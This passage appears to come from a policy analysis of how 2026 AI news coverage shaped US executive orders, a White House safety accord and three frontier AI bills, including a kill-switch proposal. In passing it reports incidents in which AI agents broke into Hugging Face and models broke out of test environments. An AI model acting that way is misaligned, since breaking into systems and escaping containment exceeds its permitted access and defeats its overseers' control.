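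Official texts can also be a poor guide to what a government does, so comparing the news with an order alone can miss important actions. Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorized mandatory licensing. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House said on social media that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department took the government's strictest action, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

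### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026, Trump brought hype framing into official language by signing an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Researchers reserve that term for AI far beyond human abilities, but under the order officials would also use it for programs such as those that sort mail. Trump asked Congress to put the term into law.

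On the same day, six companies signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it "morally binding," so companies face no penalty for breaking it. Yet the accord was also a response to a series of safety failures, and it calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

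The companies have since accepted deadlines. By December 31, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a plan for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of January, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board review. The auditors' work itself has no deadline.

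As written, these promises partly overlap with the Illinois law, which legislators defended in very different terms. Hopeful framing can therefore accompany real oversight mechanisms. The framing matters more for enforcement, because a president who has praised an industry's "tremendous self-policing" has less reason to ask Congress for fines.

### Federal bills after the 2026 incidents

Congress had no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, but the proposals before it had become stricter. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Three larger proposals on frontier AI were also under discussion by December 4, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

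| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over releases | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary could block a release | Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers would need approval before release | Formal licensing system |
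| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

All three name a regulator, a form of testing and a party responsible for it. The trade-offs are less clear. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start only after 18 months. That would give companies and officials time to prepare, but Hashim and colleagues call it "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI progress.

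The sponsors' statements are some of the best evidence that public alarm affected legislation. On September 13, five days after Coxon announced his resignation, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) opened *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* by mentioning "a lot of news and warnings this week about AI". He called rogue AI agents "science fiction come to life" and backed independent monitors inside AI companies. He introduced the MONITOR Act that autumn.

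But Schiff also wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts and companies, many of them in California, his state, and had heard about the existential threat for years. The week's news may have affected the timing of his action more than his beliefs. A politician also has a reason to mention a story readers have just seen, even if the bill was already under way.

The SAFE AI Act's three sponsors gave different reasons for the bill, though two of them cited incidents. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Don Beyer cited recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts." Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, mentioned neither, and argued that developers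 should show they had "done their homework" before wide use.

One part of the SAFE AI Act closely matches the September alarm. Hashim and colleagues say the act is the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. Under the bill, the government could require companies to limit how quickly capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Coxon had accused companies of racing toward self-improving AI. But AI company employees had already asked in July for tools to pace development, and researchers told the Senate about automated research at the September hearing. The sponsors could have taken the idea from any of them.

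Other proposals came before the alarm. On July 23 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The title refers to "catastrophic harm," but the bill imposes a technical duty that an engineer could test.

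### How one bill changed

The FRONTIER Act has the longest documented history. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the draft on June 4, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't explain why Obernolte and Trahan started writing it.

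Besides addressing catastrophe, that draft included provisions from other bills on fraud, education, the workforce, whistleblowers and data centers' energy use, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July the sponsors moved the frontier rules into their own bill. A researcher who compared only that bill with the news might conclude that fear of catastrophe had pushed out fraud and jobs, when the sponsors had only split up a long draft.

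The bill's treatment of state laws changed most. The June draft would have blocked many of them for three years. The July version would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. By December, the revised bill and its two rivals would all have left stronger state laws in place.

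Changes in party politics, not just the year's frightening news, may explain this retreat. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the July version, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte was not a formal sponsor of the December version, and by then Democrats had won the November midterms. Overriding state laws was mainly a Republican goal, so a bill without him would probably have dropped it even without the frightening news.

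### The missing comparison

Measuring how news coverage affected a law would require comparing that law with the one the government would have passed if coverage had been calmer, which nobody can observe. Even when a law matches the headlines, both may have the same cause. For example, officials and reporters both learned about Mythos from Anthropic in April 2026.

The same problem limits what these cases show about displacement. Suppose a state passes two laws on catastrophic AI risk and eight on present harms. Whether talk of extinction displaced laws on present harms depends on how many the state would have passed without it, so critics of the distraction hypothesis can't refute it just by pointing to the eight. The talk displaced two laws if the state would otherwise have passed ten, but added three if it would have passed only five.

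The cases rule out the most extreme version of the hypothesis. California, the EU and the Biden administration all regulated present harms while also dealing with severe risks, and Illinois had a law against AI discrimination in hiring before it passed SB 315. Even Congress, which has passed no frontier AI law, passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 against nonconsensual sexual images, including deepfakes. Passing laws on extinction risk can't be what kept Congress from doing more about bias or privacy, though hearings and negotiations on that risk did take time.

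Comparing places helps a little in judging whether news coverage shapes AI laws, because governments whose citizens see similar news often write different laws. Comparing dated drafts could help more. If a provision first appeared after a wave of coverage, but before any new incident, hearing, election or deal with companies, the news would be a likely source. The FRONTIER Act's three versions are too far apart for this comparison, since the break-in, the September hearing and the midterms all fell between the first and the last. Researchers would need the drafts that congressional staff exchange from week to week, which offices rarely publish.
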